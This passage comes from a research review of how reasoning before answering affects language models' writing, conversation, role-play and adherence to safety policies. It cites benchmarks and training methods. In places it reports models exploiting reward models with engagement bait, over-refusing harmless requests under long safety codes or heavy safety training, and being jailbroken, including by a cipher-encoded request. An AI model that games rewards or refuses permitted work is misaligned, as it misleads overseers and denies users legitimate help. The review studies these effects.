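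On other tasks, extra reasoning mostly did nothing or helped. On questions about office documents in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored between 59.1 and 59.8% at all four thinking depths, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 2.1 points when it could adjust its own reasoning. On interactive puzzles in *TuringSpace* (2026), more effort helped only some models, and the stronger ones did more of their thinking on the harder tasks. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a study of decisions about when to stop, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases with thinking and in 74 without. Because the tasks were different, these studies don't settle whether a newer model would still miscount an apple and an orange.

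### Taking words literally

*Entertain, then Cancel* measured something like stiffness on questions without a single correct answer. It asked models whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. Listeners usually assume so, although the sentence would be true if all of them did. In 30 of 40 open models, thinking made the literal reading of "some" or "or" more common. The everyday reading of "some" became less common by 28 points in Qwen3-8B and 51 points in Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 shifted by 21 points between its lowest and highest reasoning effort.

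After 128 tokens of thinking, Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" more often than it did without thinking, and it chose that reading less often only beyond about 512 tokens. This rise and fall is consistent with overthinking. The experimenters varied the amount of thinking on the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the pattern. Stopping the thinking early also worked as a remedy in two models.

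Thinking doesn't always make models more pedantic, though. It made both versions of DeepSeek-V4 read "some" less literally, and it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more or less literal depending on how the experimenters posed the question. The experiment also tested how models interpret language, not how they write it, and it involved no specification.

Thinking did help models understand some kinds of hints. It improved the understanding of figurative language in Qwen3 models with at least four billion parameters, and it made Qwen3-8B 17.5 points more accurate on one set of indirect answers. The grieving user's remark about tired friends is also an indirect hint, so a model that thinks first may be more likely to catch it, even if it interprets "some" more strictly.

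## Writing, conversation and role-play with reasoning switched on and off

Open-ended tasks, such as writing a condolence note, have no correct answer, so researchers mostly use LLM judges to compare responses produced with and without reasoning. Some judges give an overall verdict, while others fill in a rubric.

### Writing

*R2-Write* compared three pairs of models, one reasoning and one not, on two writing benchmarks and two sets of mathematics problems:

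| | Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | Qwen3-30B, Instruct → Thinking | DeepSeek, V3.1 → R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.2 → 71.8 (+0.8%) | 78.2 → 79.1 (+1.2%) | 78.8 → 79.0 (+0.3%) |
| HelloBench | 71.9 → 72.2 (+0.4%) | 79.8 → 80.4 (+0.7%) | 77.4 → 78.0 (+0.7%) |
| MATH-500 | 86.8 → 96.4 (+11%) | 88.2 → 97.5 (+11%) | 92.2 → 98.8 (+7%) |
| AIME 2025 | 20.9 → 67.3 (+222%) | 24.6 → 73.9 (+200%) | 43.9 → 87.5 (+99%) |

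Only the Qwen3-8B column shows one model in two modes. The two Qwen3-30B models are separate versions, and DeepSeek V3.1 and R1 are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the differences within those pairs. But in every pair, the reasoning model scored far higher on competition mathematics and almost the same on writing.

The writing scores had room to rise, since further training later brought Qwen3-8B to 83.8 on WritingBench. Without thinking, the model scored higher on MATH-500 than on WritingBench, and thinking still removed nearly three-quarters of its remaining MATH-500 errors.

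The WritingBench judge uses a checklist for each task, though, so its scores are closer to rubric scores than to measures of overall quality. A reply could become colder and still score higher by gaining a point for completeness. Larger changes in both directions may also offset each other in the averages, as they did when Senthil Kumar switched thinking on and off in tests of following instructions.

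Reasoning may improve writing so little because these models plan a piece but seldom check or revise it. *R2-Write* distinguishes matters of taste from faults that a careful reader can point to, such as repetition, a contradiction or a misread request. Reasoning should help a model fix such faults, as it does with arithmetic mistakes, but only if the model rereads its draft. For example, a model can plan to acknowledge, reassure and then suggest, and still write a second paragraph that repeats the first.

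### Conversation

In *Enjoy Your Talk*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to naturalness. One language model plays a user with a personality, a mood and a goal, and talks to the model under test for up to ten turns. An LLM judge then scores every reply for empathy, alignment with the persona and human-like manner. The score for human-like manner covers whether a reply is colloquial, flows well and has a natural rhythm, so a stiff reply should score low on it.

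Two Gemma 4 models took part both with and without thinking, in 100 conversations for each of two sets of personas. On a scale of 0 to 100, thinking changed their scores by between −2.1 and +3.8 points. Six of the twelve scores rose and six fell, and the average change was less than 0.1. Human-like manner improved in three of four cases.

Thinking made a much bigger difference to how well the models recognised what the user wanted but hadn't said, which they had to choose from eight kinds of intention. With the longer, less structured personas, both models improved from about 30% correct to about 77%. Part of this gain may come from understanding the benchmark's labels better, because several other models scored below the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

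Better recognition of intention didn't lead to better replies, according to the judge. The models answered the question about intention and wrote the reply in response to separate prompts, so a correct answer to the question could not directly improve the reply. Similarly, a model might be able to tell that the grieving user wants to talk about their father, yet never raise the matter while writing the reply.

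The scores are too imprecise to rule out a small loss of naturalness. When Gong and colleagues had a DeepSeek model rescore 46 conversations, one model's empathy score fell by 61 points and another's rose by 31. A difference of two or three points could easily come from the choice of judge.

### Variety

Judges who read one reply at a time can't tell whether many other people got much the same reply. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for this sameness in research proposals. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works that each one built on. They then gave models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea. Another model sorted the published and new ideas by motivation and method, with seven categories for each.

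| | Human papers | Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 49.7% → 71.1% | 52.2% → 59.1% |
| Method is to combine existing approaches | 5.1% | 38.7% → 52.2% | 22.5% → 30.7% |
| Distance from human motivations | – | 0.38 → 0.59 | 0.40 → 0.47 |
| Evenness of motivations | 0.93 | 0.66 → 0.48 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
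| Boilerplate, from 0 to 3 | 0.48 | 1.25 → 1.11 | 0.92 → 0.89 |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and model shares of each category. It is the proportion of a model's ideas that would have to move to another category to match the human pattern. Evenness is a normalised entropy:

evenness = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₇ log p₇) ÷ log 7

where each p is the share of ideas in one category. It equals 1 if all seven kinds are equally common and 0 if every idea is of the same kind.

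Both models already relied heavily on connecting and combining things, and thinking made them do it more. But individual ideas became slightly less generic, according to the boilerplate ratings. A reader might well prefer a single idea produced with thinking on, and would have to read fifty to notice how often the models connected and combined things.

This is better evidence for the template hypothesis than the earlier study, which found that suppressing the chain of thought made answers hardly more varied. The results are compatible because that study measured variety of meaning, and two proposals about different proteins can differ completely in meaning while both amount to "combine method X with method Y". Similarly, two condolence notes could mention different fathers but follow the same plan.

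The prompt may have contributed, because it included an instruction to look for gaps across the papers the models had read. A model that thinks about this instruction for longer may become more likely to connect the papers. The scientists had no such instruction. Chen and colleagues found that rewording the prompt didn't remove the models' general tendency to connect things, but thinking about the instruction could still have strengthened that tendency. If so, deliberating about an instruction narrowed the output, which is close to what the claim about specifications predicts.

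### Losses that come from training

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, found that training models to reason makes them less helpful. They mostly compared chat models with versions that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's chains of thought. Qwen2.5-32B met every requirement on 77.3% of IFEval's prompts, while two reasoning versions of it did so on 54.2% and 37.3%.

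The losses were much smaller in conversation. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn exchanges that GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10, the chat model averaged 8.32 and the two reasoning versions averaged 8.16 and 7.98.

Thinking does not seem to be what lowered the scores. When Zhao and colleagues made the reasoning versions answer at once, by inserting the marker that ends the thinking straight after the request, the scores fell further, to 8.03 and 7.91. A reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 8.03 to 7.33, although the original chat model had scored 8.11. Of the five models tested this way, only QwQ-32B did better without thinking, by 0.06.

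So the training seems to have made these models less helpful in conversation, and thinking partly made up for it. Switching thinking off would usually make them even less helpful. They may do badly without thinking because they had learned to answer only after a chain of thought, but that would also be an effect of training.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with a summary by GPT-4o. This slightly raised the conversation scores of three of the five models, which suggests that those three had been reasoning for longer than was useful. However, GPT-4o may have improved the reasoning as well as shortened it.

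### Role-play

In role-play, a model speaks as a character described in a written profile. The profile is a kind of specification, so role-play comes closer to testing deliberation over rules than most writing tasks do. However, a profile defines a voice and a personality, while a safety policy mostly sets limits.

*Thinking in Character* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which reasoning can make role-play worse. One is attention diversion, in which the model focuses on the problem and loses track of the character it is playing. The other is style drift, in which the model reasons in a formal, orderly way where the character would be emotional or impulsive, and its reply no longer sounds like the character.

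They trained a small Llama model to reason before it spoke, using examples from a larger reasoning model, and then varied how much it reasoned. To make it continue, they replaced the marker that ends the reasoning with words such as "wait". An automated judge scored the replies on CharacterBench, a test of how well models play characters:

| | No thinking | Short thinking | Ordinary thinking | Forced longer thinking |
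|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 2.61 | 2.73 | 2.68 | 2.14 |
| Engagement | 2.83 | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.62 |
| Empathetic responsiveness | 2.93 | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.53 |
| Keeping within the character's knowledge | 3.31 | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.93 |
| Moral stability | 4.73 | 4.79 | 4.78 | 4.96 |
| Average of all 13 scores | 3.49 | 3.51 | 3.57 | 3.05 |

Ordinary thinking slightly raised the average but lowered empathy. Making the model think for longer improved how well it respected limits and behaved morally, but weakened the qualities that make a character pleasant to talk to. This is the trade-off people mean when they complain that rules make a model stiff. In a separate multiple-choice test, the model's score for recognising humour and sarcasm fell from 75.0 without thinking to 67.7 with ordinary thinking and 59.0 with longer thinking, while its understanding of situations improved.

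The largest losses appeared only when a test forced the model to keep thinking after it had finished, which is an artificial condition. The drop in the empathy score under ordinary thinking is harder to dismiss, but it is only one score for one small model.

To prevent these problems, Tang and colleagues first had the larger model reason as the character, with rule-like prompts about the character's emotions, experience, standpoint and motives, and trained the small model on the results. They then trained the small model on pairs of reasoning passages for the same scene, to favour the one in a suitable style over the one in an unsuitable style. The average rose to 3.69 and human-likeness to 2.78.

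Nearly all the improvement in human-likeness came from the first step, reasoning in character. Human-likeness was still 2.76 without the style training, and engagement was slightly higher than with it. Removing the reasoning in character lowered human-likeness to 2.30 and engagement to 2.22. Formal language leaking from the reasoning was therefore probably not the main problem. The model apparently needed to keep track of the character, and reasoning about a written description of the character helped it do so. Empathy was an exception, as even the full method scored 2.79, below the 2.93 the earlier model reached without thinking.

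In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted models to work out what the other person means before speaking, then how the character would feel about it, then what the character would naturally do, even if that is unwise. This raised the scores of Llama 3.3 70B by 5.2% on one benchmark and 4.2% on CharacterBench. But it lowered the CharacterBench score of the smaller Qwen2.5-14B from 3.77 to 3.68. An older method that makes the model fill in a fixed set of fields lowered it to 3.63.

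Deliberating helped the stronger model here and hurt the weaker one, whereas the Dreyfus brothers' account implies that it hurts stronger performers more. The two models come from different developers, so size may not explain the difference. Still, the result fits Montero's view that deliberation mainly harms those who do it badly.

### Training models to think before they reply

If that view is right, better training should remove the harm. Researchers at Meta and two universities tested this in *Thinking LLMs* (2024), at a time when models reasoned mostly about mathematics and logic. Their method, Thought Preference Optimization, works in rounds:

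1. The researchers prompt an ordinary chat model, Llama 3 8B, to write its thoughts and then a reply. One version of the prompt asks for a draft and an evaluation of the draft. They collect eight outputs for each instruction.
2. They remove the thoughts, and a judge model scores the replies alone.
3. They subtract a penalty for length, because judges tend to favour long replies.
4. They take the outputs with the best and worst replies, put the thoughts back, and train the model to make the better output more likely and the worse one less likely.
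5. They repeat this with 5,000 new instructions and the updated model.

The judge never sees the thoughts, so the model gets no credit for thoughts that merely sound sensible. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model in the same way without thoughts. GPT-4 then judged both on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests:

| Win rate after each round of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
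| Replying directly | 24.9% | 37.6% | 41.1% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| Thinking first | 16.4% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 52.5% | 50.8% |

Thinking made responses worse at first but better by the second round of training. By the fourth round, its lead was only 2.4 points, so thinking contributed much less than the training itself. Thinking also helped with requests that don't obviously call for reasoning, such as those about marketing, health and translation. The thoughts became about 30% shorter over the four rounds, although nothing in the training directly pushed the model to shorten them. The untrained model did worse with thinking because it hadn't learned to do it well, so testing only that model would have led to the wrong conclusion that thinking is bad for ordinary requests.

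One published example shows the limits of planning. Asked for a poem in the style of Pablo Neruda, the model noted that his work is passionate and sensual and often deals with love and politics. It then wrote rhyming couplets, although Neruda is best known for verse that doesn't rhyme. The researchers present the example as a success of planning, but the model also seems to have focused on what is easiest to describe about his style.

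*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) develops the idea with a method called reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking. The model reads a request x, writes its reasoning z and then gives a reply y. A reward model trained on human preferences between replies assigns a score r(x, y). Because z is not scored, reasoning again raises the score only if it improves the reply.

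Most models first learned the format from about 6,000 examples by Gemini 2.5 Flash, then practised on about 7,500 real requests. For every model that reasoned, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a twin with the same examples and rewards but no reasoning. These are the LLM-judged scores of the finished models:

| Starting model | Chat, without → with reasoning | Creative writing, without → with reasoning |
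|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1 → 35.4 | 84.2 → 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 35.8 → 44.0 | 83.6 → 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0 → 34.7 | 60.9 → 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 31.8 → 39.2 | 72.6 → 75.6 |

Reasoning improved chat in all four pairs and creative writing in three. The exception, the first Llama model, is probably not just chance. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained that model with two other reward models, reasoning improved chat both times but lowered the creative writing score, from 82.2 to 80.4 and from 71.2 to 63.3. With different examples at the start, however, the creative writing score rose by 0.7 points.

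The effect of reasoning depends heavily on how the model was trained to do it. On WildBench, a test of everyday requests scored from −100 to 100, a Llama model that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 scored −10.2. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored −7.0, and the version trained with model-rewarded thinking scored 50.4.

Bhaskar and colleagues also examined how their best model's reasoning had changed. Before reinforcement learning, it tended to plan section by section and work through a checklist. Afterwards, it more often began by listing the constraints in the request, grouped its ideas into themes, and went back to adjust earlier parts of the plan. Its chat scores rose at the same time. This is evidence against the idea that attention to constraints always makes conversation worse, though it doesn't prove that such attention improved the replies.

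Both kinds of model also exploited the reward model. Those without reasoning used obvious features such as bullet lists, while those with reasoning used subtler ones such as engagement bait. In a reply to a bereaved person, a question meant only to keep them talking might easily seem warm.

### Rewarding useful revisions

Both methods leave the model to find out what kind of thinking helps, whereas *R2-Write* teaches it to revise. A writer model produces a draft, and a judge model criticises it against a rubric. The writer then rephrases the criticism as if it were its own ("Wait, I found that…") and rewrites the draft. The process keeps only revisions that raise the judge's score. *R2-Write* trains Qwen3-8B on 3,000 of these examples, then applies reinforcement learning.

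The reward has two parts. The reply earns 1 if a judge prefers it to a good reference answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Each passage of reflection earns +1 if it identifies a real fault, proposes a change that fits the rubric and leads to that change in the final reply. Otherwise it earns −1. When the reply at least ties with the reference, the total is

reward = α × score for the reply + (1 − α) × average score for the reflections

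where α is a weight between 0 and 1. A reply that loses earns nothing, so the model can't profit from elegant reflections on a poor reply.

Qwen3-8B improved from 71.8 to 83.8 on WritingBench, but only part of the gain came from learning to revise. Training on just the final replies, without the reasoning, raised the score to 76.7. Training it to imitate a larger model's ordinary reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, raised it to 80.2. The remaining 3.6 points are a fair estimate of what the training in revision added. The reasoning was also about 20% shorter when reinforcement learning included a reward for reflections than when it didn't, so the model didn't improve simply by thinking for longer.

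A model classified about 70% of the useful revisions on WritingBench as improving qualities such as clarity, coherence or depth, 20% as correcting facts or logic, and only 10.5% as making the reply meet a stated requirement. This suggests that reasoning may improve more than compliance. But the model that made the revisions learned what counts as an improvement from rubrics, and WritingBench also uses checklists, so the model could score well by writing for checklists, whether or not people enjoyed reading the result.

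The role-play experiments show that a model can lose a character's voice without losing reward. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason in character, with an LLM judge supplying most of the reward. With a standard reinforcement learning method, its score for human-likeness on one benchmark rose from 33.2 to 42.5, while its faithfulness to the character fell from 37.4 to 34.5. During training, models kept producing stock phrases that would suit almost any character, even as their rewards rose.

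Xu and colleagues trace this to the way the reward spreads over a reply. If the judge likes the reply as a whole, training reinforces its stock phrases as strongly as the words that only this character would use. Their solution is to estimate how much the profile affects each token:

effect of the profile = uncertainty without the profile − uncertainty with the profile

Uncertainty here is the entropy of the model's predictions for the next token. A large difference in uncertainty, in either direction, means the profile matters at that point. Training then reinforces tokens at those points more strongly in good replies and penalises them less in bad ones. This training brought faithfulness back to 37.5, about where it had started, and raised human-likeness further, to 44.7.

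Reasoning still helped when the training took account of the character. With the same reinforcement learning method, the version that reasoned scored 47.7 on that benchmark, compared with 44.7 for the version that didn't. On CharacterBench, the gap was only 0.02. Xu and colleagues' method might also suit condolence notes if the user's message replaced the profile, because it would then reinforce the words that depend on what that person wrote.

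### Average quality and what people prefer

For models without suitable training, reasoning seems to have close to zero effect on open-ended quality on average. Some results are positive and others negative, and the clearest losses come from forcing a model to reason for longer or in a way it hasn't learned. Training that rewards the final reply makes the effect positive, usually by a few points. That improvement is no reason to expect variety or voice to recover, because each reply is scored separately, and a model that gives everyone the same good reply gets the same reward as one that varies its replies.

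These comparisons relied little on human readers. Five doctoral students preferred Xu and colleagues' finished models to the untrained originals 70% of the time, but the models differed in training as well as in reasoning. In a closer test by Bhaskar and colleagues, people judged one reasoning Llama model's replies on WildBench to be better than those of a counterpart that replied directly. The same reasoning model had done worse in creative writing, so a preference for its everyday replies may not extend to its fiction.

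Apart from the role-play experiments, these studies mostly compare replies to prompts that contain no specification, so they can't show whether rules make the harm worse. A good first test would use Bhaskar and colleagues' paired models. An experimenter could give both models in a pair the same requests, with and without a page of rules on tone, and ask people which replies they would rather receive.

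## Models that reason about safety policies and constitutions before answering

Since 2024, companies have trained assistants to reason about written policies before they reply. Research on these models is more relevant to the claim than research on stories or role-play, because the models deliberate over rules. But it mostly measures whether they refuse dangerous requests and help with harmless ones, and a model can do both while still sounding generic and impersonal.

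### Rules for the judge

An earlier method gave the rules to a judge rather than to the assistant. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful replies. They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and had a model use them to criticise and rewrite its own replies. After training on the rewrites, the model produced pairs of replies, and a judge model chose the better one in each pair according to a principle. Those choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

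In one version, the judge model wrote a chain of thought before choosing. It then gave almost every choice a probability near 100%, so Bai and colleagues restricted the probabilities to between 40 and 60%. Without this restriction, the assistant learned to give more extreme replies.

Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant to ones trained on earlier human labels for harm. The training was partly meant to stop the assistant from dodging difficult requests and have it explain its objections instead. With too much training, however, it became harsh with people who made harmful requests, or answered most such requests with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

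People who call a model stiff have this kind of boilerplate in mind, but the assistant hadn't reasoned about the constitution before writing it. OpenAI points out that Constitutional AI uses its principles only to generate training data and never teaches the model their text. The boilerplate must therefore have come from training. A reassuring sentence presumably earned a little extra reward in almost any reply, so the model learned to add one nearly every time.

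### Teaching the model the policy

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which it used for its o-series reasoning models, does teach the model the text. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It sorts safety-related requests into categories and adds the policy for the relevant category to each prompt. The model reasons about the policy and replies.
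3. A judge model that can read the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, which is the request, a chain of thought that refers to the policy, and the reply.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, and a judge with access to the policy supplies part of the reward.

Because the training examples no longer contain the policy, the model can reproduce the reasoning only by remembering what the policy requires.

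OpenAI compared the resulting model, o1, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Overall, o1 gave fewer unsafe answers without refusing more harmless requests. This is some evidence against the idea that reasoning about a policy makes a model apply it mechanically, since a model that refused more of everything would have done better on the jailbreaks but worse on the harmless requests. However, the four models differ in many ways besides deliberation.

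OpenAI's policies also cover how to phrase a sensitive reply, and o1 followed these style guidelines more closely than GPT-4o did. But in its system card for o1, a report on the model's safety testing, OpenAI notes that some of o1's refusals were terser than GPT-4o's and left out resources and explanations. Outside testers sometimes preferred GPT-4o's fuller refusals.

The guidelines may be why o1's refusals were terse. OpenAI's example of a refusal that follows them reads, in full, "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." If o1 was terse because it followed the guidelines well, a model that followed them without reasoning would have been just as terse. The testers' preference would then be a reason to rewrite the guidelines, but little evidence about whether o1 should reason about them.

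The testers also found that OpenAI's policies interfered with good answers to some health questions, where o1 resisted attributing traits to people even though those traits were relevant. This looks more like a fault in deliberation, similar to GPT-4o's trouble with the vehicle labels, where reasoning led it to keep applying a general rule to the exceptions. But the cause could equally be a policy that didn't mention health.

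### Square reasoning, plain answer

OpenAI published a chain of thought from o1 to illustrate the method. In it, a user asks, in a simple letter-substitution cipher, how to take payments for a porn site so that the police can't trace them. The model decodes the message, notes that it should check the policy, and calls the request disallowed. It then considers an instruction to answer in plain text, calls the request disallowed again, and concludes that it must refuse.

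In *On Deliberative Alignment*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wonders whether the model is being "square" or even "terminally uncool". He would think the same of a person who reasoned this way, though he agrees the model gets the right answer for the right reason. He also finds it hard to imagine the same chain of thought from a model based on Anthropic's Sonnet or Opus.

He objects to the reasoning, which users mostly don't see. They see a one-sentence refusal, which a model could have written word for word without reasoning. So reasoning can be square without making the answer any squarer, at least when the answer is too short to have much of a manner. In a condolence note, the manner of the reasoning would have far more room to show.

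Mowshowitz thinks deliberative alignment works well for stopping models from giving harmful answers, but his main worry is that OpenAI is coming to treat safety as a matter of not technically breaking written rules. He compares it to telling someone to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations. That is good advice if the manual is right and the person already understands its purpose. The same applies to prose, since a writer can follow every rule in a style guide and still be dull.

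How much of the reasoning gets into the answer probably depends on what the training rewards. *SAVeR²* (2026), a more recent safety training method, grades the answer partly on how strictly it follows from the reasoning. Its grading prompt requires the answer to be the "direct, faithful, and sole product" of the thinking. An answer earns 0.4 points if every argument in it comes from the reasoning, but only 0.2 if it relies on assumptions missing from the reasoning. A model might therefore lose points for asking a grieving user about their father, instead of suggesting a counsellor, if it hadn't argued for that choice in its reasoning first.

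There is good reason to require a model's answers to follow from its reasoning, since people can't otherwise use that reasoning to check on the model. But the requirement also strengthens any link between stiff reasoning and stiff answers. OpenAI's successor to deliberative alignment gives the model more freedom, because it bases the reward only on the request and the final reply.

### Rewarding help as well as compliance

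*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes that successor. The paper begins with a weakness of o3, a model that OpenAI had trained to decide whether to comply or refuse. The model had learned to judge the request, although the danger lay in the answer. It gave full instructions when someone asked for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a small firework charge from a distance, but refused outright when someone asked for the same facts in slightly more suspicious words.

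Yuan and colleagues kept the first stage of deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about the policy, but gave it three options instead of two. It can answer in full, give general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, or decline while explaining why and suggesting something else. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the safety of the reply, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

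reward = h × s

In an invented example, a reply with full instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview scores 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Unlike a reward for correct refusals alone, this reward favors the most useful reply that the policy allows.

To test the change, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that both reasoned about the policies and differed only in their safety training. It gave them 2,000 real requests on topics related to illegal behaviour, some of them harmless. Three to five people judged each pair of replies, shown in random order, without knowing which reply came from which version. People also compared replies from o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training.

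| | Trained to refuse | Trained for safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Matched versions: replies that people rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched versions: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: replies that people rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

(The remaining comparisons of helpfulness were ties.)

Human raters also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. Their ratings are particularly useful because OpenAI's automated measure of helpfulness favoured these models almost by definition. It gave a hard refusal the lowest mark, 1 out of 4, and a refusal with some safety advice at least a 2.

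The matched versions show that people can like a deliberating model's replies much better without the model deliberating any less. In this case the problem came largely from what the training rewarded. The experiment can't show whether deliberation itself makes replies worse, though, because every version deliberated before answering. Raters also judged how safe and helpful the replies were, but weren't asked which sounded more natural. GPT-5's published reply to the firework question is more useful than a flat refusal, but it moves from an apology to a reason, a list of alternatives and an offer of further help, an outline that would suit almost any request the model has to decline.

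Studies of these models come closest to testing the claim directly. But there seems to be no published study in which blinded raters judge how natural a model's replies sound with and without reasoning over the same specification.

### Handing the rules to models without the training

Many developers can't train a model to know their policy, so they put the policy in the prompt and tell the model to reason about it. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* with two Llama 3 models, which don't normally reason before answering, and a small reasoning model, Deepthought-8B. In one condition, the models answered as usual. In another, they received a long safety code modelled on OpenAI's and had to cite the relevant parts, decide whether to comply, and then reply. In a third, they received some example cases and a short code with advice such as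 reflecting on social norms and the law.

The long code made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. Jin and colleagues suspect that it made them look too hard for signs of danger, so that a word like "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company could trigger a refusal. It didn't reliably make them safer either. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded when an automated method had rewritten them as jailbreaks:

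| | No code, no added reasoning | Reasoning over the long code | Reasoning over the short code and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.4% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 33.6% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Deepthought-8B | 84.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% |

Reasoning about rules made the Llama models less helpful to ordinary users and easier to fool. It made the reasoning model harder to fool but also less helpful.

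Unfortunately, Jin and colleagues added the rules and the reasoning together. In the notation of the four-condition experiment, they compared A with D, and

A − D = (A − C) + (C − D)

where the first difference is the cost of having the rules in the prompt and the second is the cost of reasoning about them. Some or all of the lost helpfulness could come from the rules alone. Helpfulness here also means that a language model found the reply informative and not a refusal, so the study can't tell us whether the replies that did help had become stiffer.

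Jin and colleagues copied OpenAI's procedure on a small scale, with 500 examples, and found that models trained to reason about the code lost much less helpfulness than models that had it in their prompts. Examples built from the short code and cases worked better than those built from the long code. Their final method used reinforcement learning with a simple reward that gave −1 for complying with a harmful request, 0 for refusing without reasoning, and 1 for refusing with reasoning. They also penalised the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. After this training, Deepthought-8B answered 91.2% of harmless requests, up from 88.8% before any of it, and Llama 3 8B answered 89.1%, up from 88.0%.

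The gains are small, but they show that a model can learn to reason about safety without becoming more likely to refuse. Jin and colleagues compare codes to statutes and cases to precedents, which show how a general law applies to particular people. The Dreyfus brothers' report had also suggested that people reason better about a rule when it comes with a familiar example.

### The same rules, with thinking on and off

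Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning separately from the effect of adding rules. Every prompt in SpecBench contains the rules for its application, so comparing a model's two modes (C and D) shows the effect of thinking under the same rules. They also score safety (the share of replies that break no safety rule) and behaviour (the average share of applicable behavioural rules met) separately.

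| | Safety, thinking off → on | Behaviour, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.3 → 52.6 | 47.5 → 54.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 → 66.7 | 66.9 → 71.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.3 → 70.0 | 70.6 → 73.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.7 → 71.8 | 67.7 → 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3 → 84.7 | 71.5 → 73.5 |

Thinking raised the behaviour scores of all six Qwen3 models and both Gemini models, by between 2 and 10 points, and raised the safety scores of all but the two smallest models. If thinking made models so focused on safety that they neglected everything else, their behaviour scores would have fallen as their safety scores rose.

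Zhang and colleagues tried a staged method called Align3 on Qwen3-14B. It raised the safety score further, from 70.0 to 76.4, and the behaviour score from 73.8 to 74.8. Align3 gives the model the safety rules only when it is about to stop thinking, then has it correct its plan. Simply making the model think for longer changed neither score by more than 0.3 points, so the extra benefit came from the content of the model's thinking rather than its length.

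Asking a model to improve its own finished reply had mixed results. After 15 rounds of criticism and revision, Qwen3-14B's behaviour score without thinking rose from 70.6 to 77.6, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 66.0 to 43.5. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the weaker model having only its own judgement to guide it.

Models with heavy safety training did score much worse for behaviour. One version of Llama 3.1 8B with this training scored 89.3 for safety but only 36.9 for behaviour, because it refused so many risky questions. The ordinary version scored 56.9 and 66.0. This difference came from training, as did the boilerplate in Constitutional AI, and it is far larger than any effect of switching thinking on.

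SpecBench would be a convenient starting point for the missing human test. An experimenter could have one model write pairs of children's stories, with thinking on for one and off for the other, and ask parents which they would rather read aloud. The parents' choices would replace an LLM judge's decision about whether a story is engaging. This would measure C − D, but measuring the extra loss would also require stories from prompts without rules.

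Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) made the same comparison in an older study, *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, and got the opposite result. They wrote rules for four tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. One rule was that a person's nationality should not affect the answer. They put the rules in the prompts of seven models, and in some prompts also told the model to state which rules applied, and why, before it answered.

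Including the rules helped the larger models on average, but asking for justifications lowered average performance in most cases. Only two of the seven models, Zephyr and an early ChatGPT, wrote justifications. Most of the others ignored the instruction, so any drop in their performance came from the longer prompt rather than from deliberation.

ChatGPT identified the relevant rule more often than chance, but doing so correlated only weakly with answering correctly (all correlations were below 0.4). So choosing the wrong rule explains only part of the harm. The rest may come from misapplying the rule, as Ryle's regress suggests. For example, a model could identify the rule that nationality shouldn't matter and still get a sentence's sentiment wrong.

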